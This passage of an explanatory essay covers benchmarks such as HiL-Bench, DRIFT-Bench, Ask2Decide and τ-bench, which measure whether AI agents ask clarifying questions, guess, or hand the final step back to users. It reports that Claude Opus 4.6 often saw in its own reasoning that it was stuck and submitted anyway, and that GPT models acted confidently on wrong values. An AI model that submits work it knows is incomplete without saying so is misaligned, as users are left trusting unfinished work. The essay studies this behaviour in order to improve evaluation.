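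| Model | SQL, answers supplied | SQL, agent must ask | SQL Ask-F1 | Software, answers supplied | Software, agent must ask | Software Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 62.0% | 69% | 12% | 28.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 52.7% | 88% | 7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% | 17% | 28.7% | 64% | 2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 87% | 5% | 18.8% | 72% | 3% | 35.7% |

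Success fell from 86–91% to at most 38% on SQL tasks, and from 64–88% to at most 12% on software tasks. This is partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. Opus 4.6 resolved 62% of the gaps in SQL tasks. If it had a 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps independently, it would resolve all four in only 15% of attempts, and would do so at least once in three attempts 38% of the time. The match with its actual score is partly luck, because the gaps aren't independent and the agent can fail for other reasons. But the calculation shows how a moderate weakness at each gap can produce a very low pass rate. Users whose requests have only one gap should get better results.

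Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 on software tasks but the highest success rate. It resolved about as many gaps as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 28% of its questions were relevant, compared with 57% of Gemini's. Readers need both scores to see that a user would have got more finished work from Opus 4.6 but also more irrelevant questions.

The model families also failed in different ways. A language model classified over 3,600 failed runs, and the patterns were broadly stable for each family:

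- **GPT models** acted confidently on wrong beliefs. On SQL tasks, 73–93% of their failures in using tools involved the right tool with the wrong values. Being able to ask changed little, because they seldom noticed that anything was missing.
- **Claude Opus 4.6** often noticed the problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of its failures to follow the user's intent, its reasoning acknowledged that it was stuck, and it submitted its work anyway.
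- **Gemini 3.1 Pro** asked broad questions on SQL tasks, where the answers helped it go on to finish more of the work. On software tasks, the option to ask helped it much less.

An agent that doesn't notice gaps in its instructions needs better detection, perhaps from a second agent. For an agent that notices a gap and submits anyway, a rule that blocks submission while a gap remains might help more.

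### Scores of newer models

These results are far out of date. In early December 2026, Meta's Muse Wonder ranked first on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. The margins of error are over four percentage points, so the order of these three is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.0%.

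The ranking's score column has no label, but it appears to show pass@3 across both kinds of task, because the figures for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 match the averages in the paper. Opus 4.6 scores 38.3% in the ranking but about 25% in the paper, so the setup may have changed for some models. The best score is now roughly double even the 38.3% figure.

Newer models are better at the underlying work, and their developers may also have trained them to ask. Elfeki and colleagues showed that training on such tasks helps, and 200 of the 300 tasks are public. A high score might therefore reflect some familiarity with the kinds of gap in HiL-Bench, and that familiarity may not help an agent choose a folder.

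### When asking makes things worse

In DRIFT-Bench, Bao and colleagues inserted four kinds of fault into tasks that models could solve when the instructions were sound. They altered the goal, added a false assumption, removed or changed a value, or made the wording ambiguous. Some tasks involved an operating system or database that the agent could inspect. Others used online services, where the agent saw only the reply to each request.

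The agent could ask for a value, offer a choice, suggest an alternative, request confirmation of a risky action or report that it was blocked. Without these options, faults in the values reduced success by an average of 50% on operating-system and database tasks, and 20% on online services.

On the operating-system and database tasks, being able to ask raised success by about 20 percentage points when a value was faulty and 15 when the wording was ambiguous. On the service tasks, it lowered success for every kind of fault, including by about 25 points when the wording was ambiguous. Bao and colleagues found two main reasons for the drop. After switching to conversation, agents misformatted requests that they had previously formatted correctly. They also mistook technical errors for unclear instructions and gave up. An office agent could similarly ask which folder to use and then write the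 path incorrectly.

The simulated users had five styles of decision-making. Across seven models, agents succeeded on an average of 70% of tasks with hurried, impulsive users and 57% with users who avoided giving details. Llama 4's success rate ranged from 68% to 42%. Testing with only one helpful user would miss these differences.

### Lucky guesses and wide targets

Tests that check only the final state reward lucky guesses, and counting the best of three attempts makes this worse. An agent with a 70% chance of guessing right has a 97% chance of at least one success in three attempts.

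*The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test that repeats each task 20 times and checks the records the agent leaves behind. An agent that is right 70% of the time has less than a 0.1% chance of succeeding in all 20 runs, while one that asks and reaches the right folder 98% of the time has a 67% chance.

Repeating a test won't reveal that an agent is guessing if it makes the same guess every time. An agent that saves every report in Finance/Reports will succeed 20 times out of 20 if that happens to be the right folder in the test, even though the instruction didn't specify one. The test has to include users who give the same instruction but want different folders.

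A final-state check can also be too strict. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play customers in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that compares the final database with one expected state. The participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark failed successful, and 33% of those it passed unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants may have missed some database errors, but a check that permits only one result also rejects others that a user would accept.

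Navigation benchmarks tend to count stops too far from the goal as successes. Room-to-Room, a standard indoor benchmark from 2018, allows any stop within three metres of the goal. AerialVLN, a 2023 benchmark for drones in simulated cities, allows 20 metres. A circle with that radius covers about 1,250 square metres, which could include several houses and their gardens, so a drone could pass while hovering over a neighbour's property. The hand-marked regions in *CoFiNav* are a better model for deliveries because their edges can follow the fence.

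### When guessing or handing back would be right

Elfeki and colleagues excluded from HiL-Bench any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. This removes most lucky guesses, but it also means the benchmark can't show when guessing is right. An agent could do well on it and still ask where to save a report when the 12 earlier ones are all in one folder. Every task also has gaps, so HiL-Bench, unlike *Ambig-SWE*, can't test whether agents ask needless questions when instructions are complete.

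LHAW's benign variants help here, since an agent that asks about them is probably wasting the user's time. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) presents Ask2Decide, a benchmark that includes a more direct test. Its 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, leave out both facts that change the best plan and similarly worded facts that don't. A program that finds the best plan determines which facts matter. Four leading models uncovered 39–52% of the important facts and 32–41% of the unimportant ones, so they barely distinguished between the two.

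None of these benchmarks fully scores leaving the final step to the user. In HiL-Bench, an agent fails if it prepares the code but leaves one clearly marked choice to the user. DRIFT-Bench comes closest with its safe action rate, the share of tasks involving risky tools in which the agent used none of them before asking an effective question. The rate was nearly 60% when the goal was faulty but only about 29% when a value or an assumption was faulty.

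An agent that does nothing would have a perfect safe action rate, and one that correctly takes a risky action without needing to ask gets no credit. The rate also doesn't measure whether the agent prepared the work or showed the user what was left to approve. To reward agents for handing the final step back to the user, a test has to count the work the agent saved the user and the mistakes the user then caught.

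### Simulated users and real people

Most of these results depend on language models that play the user. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with a simulator. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people.

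The simulators were more polite than people and supplied more details at once. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. A real customer might begin "I need help with a return" and leave the agent to ask for the order number. Simulators often give the number without being asked, so the test can't measure how the agent handles the missing information.

Making a simulator more realistic is also difficult. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Models built to imitate users did no better than the best general-purpose models.

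*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's score can depend on which model simulates the user. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded on 67.0% of τ-bench shopping tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and on 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A nine-point difference between two agents in different studies could therefore come entirely from their simulated users.

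The researchers also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. On the hardest tasks, the agent had never succeeded with a simulated user but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. On moderately difficult tasks, its success rate fell from 60% with a simulated user to 39.0% with Americans. Some improvement on the hardest tasks was to be expected, because the researchers picked tasks that the agent had failed five times out of five, and some of those failures would have been bad luck.

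The agent also succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%) than with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%), and the simulator's results matched the first group's less closely. Testing with a single simulated user would hide this difference.

The most relevant comparison for endpoints comes from Ask2Decide, for which Zhou collected 79 sessions with 19 people. After the agent proposed a wrong plan, people's replies left out the fact that would correct it 43% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. If people reviewing an agent's final step also failed to correct 43% of its wrong guesses, they would catch 57%. In the earlier overwriting example, they would need to catch 70% for leaving the final step to the user to be better than asking. The comparison is rough, because replying to a plan isn't the same as approving a file operation,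 but it is a reason not to assume that users will be attentive.

These studies involved customer service and planning, and the customers were following a script. Someone who really wants a report in a certain folder may answer more readily than someone playing a part, but may also be less patient.

### What happens in real use

Records of real use avoid the problem of scripted users. Anthropic examined 500,000 cases in which Claude Code stopped and 500,000 in which a user interrupted it. Its reasons for stopping included offering a choice of approach, clarifying vague requests, requesting missing credentials or access (12% of stops) and getting approval before acting (11%). Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), but in 7% of cases they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or deploying the code.

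People therefore already use something like handing back, although the benchmarks barely score it. The 32% figure suggests that agents often continue when they lack something the user knows. But Anthropic can't tell from these records which endpoint the user wanted, so it can't count the wrong guesses that went unnoticed. Claude classified the data, which come from late 2025 and early 2026 and mostly concern programming.

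In a separate sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. A test that copied ordinary use would therefore contain too few of these actions to measure the mistakes that could cause the largest losses. Testers need to include extra irreversible actions, then give them less weight in the results if they want to estimate performance in everyday work.

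### A test for endpoints

A better test could start with one instruction, "save the report", and 100 user profiles. The users all say the same thing but want different endpoints, which the agent can't see. What it can see is each user's files, and these give a fair indication of how likely each endpoint is. The test then has three versions, using the losses from the earlier examples:

- **Usual folder clear:** 95 users want the usual folder and five want another. A wrong folder loses 10 minutes.
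- **Folder unclear:** 70 users want one folder and 30 want another. A wrong folder again loses 10 minutes.
- **Overwriting:** 95 users want the agent to replace the old report, but five need to keep it, and it is the only copy. A wrong guess loses 200 minutes.

Each question takes one minute, and 2% of answers still lead to the wrong endpoint. Handing the final step back takes two minutes, and the simulated user then catches only some of the wrong guesses. An agent's score is the average number of minutes lost, so lower is better. The table shows what four policies would score on the three versions.

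| Policy | User catches 90% of wrong guesses | User catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the likeliest endpoint | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Always ask one question | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always hand back | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Choose the best response each time | 1.6 | 2.2 |

An agent has to use all three responses to get the best score with the attentive user. With the less attentive user, it should ask before overwriting instead of leaving the final step to them. The guessing agent has the worst score here, but it would score about 99% on a conventional pass@3 test if its guesses varied independently between attempts.

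Designers should tell the agent the penalty for asking a question, and vary it to see whether the agent's behavior changes. The agent should get credit for leaving the final step to the user only if it prepares the action and shows the user what it filled in. If it simply stops, its score should drop by the time the user would need to do the whole task, perhaps 15 minutes. Some runs should use complete instructions, so that designers can separate poor execution from poor guessing and count needless questions. Others should include details that make no difference, as in Ask2Decide.

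Rare, large losses would make the results noisy. In the overwriting task, a guess loses the user either nothing or 200 minutes, so estimating the average loss with a standard error of one minute would take about 1,900 runs. But the designers know what all 100 users want, so they can score each guess against every profile. Replacing the old report then counts as an average loss of 10 minutes, whichever user the agent was working for.

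The penalties and the catch rate should come from real people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the agents rank in the same order. For this test, participants should give the agent their own files and preferences, or at least choose an endpoint before they see what the agent proposes. Otherwise they may accept its suggestion and decide afterwards that it was what they wanted.

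A delivery version would need a map instead of folders. The designers could mark the customer's porch, the back patio, the neighbour's garden and the pool as separate regions, and vary the losses by customer. They could reuse the earlier losses for a wrong door or a wrong house, and the loss for a parcel in the pool would be the value of the goods. The drone could ask before take-off, show a photo before release or return to the depot, each at a set price.
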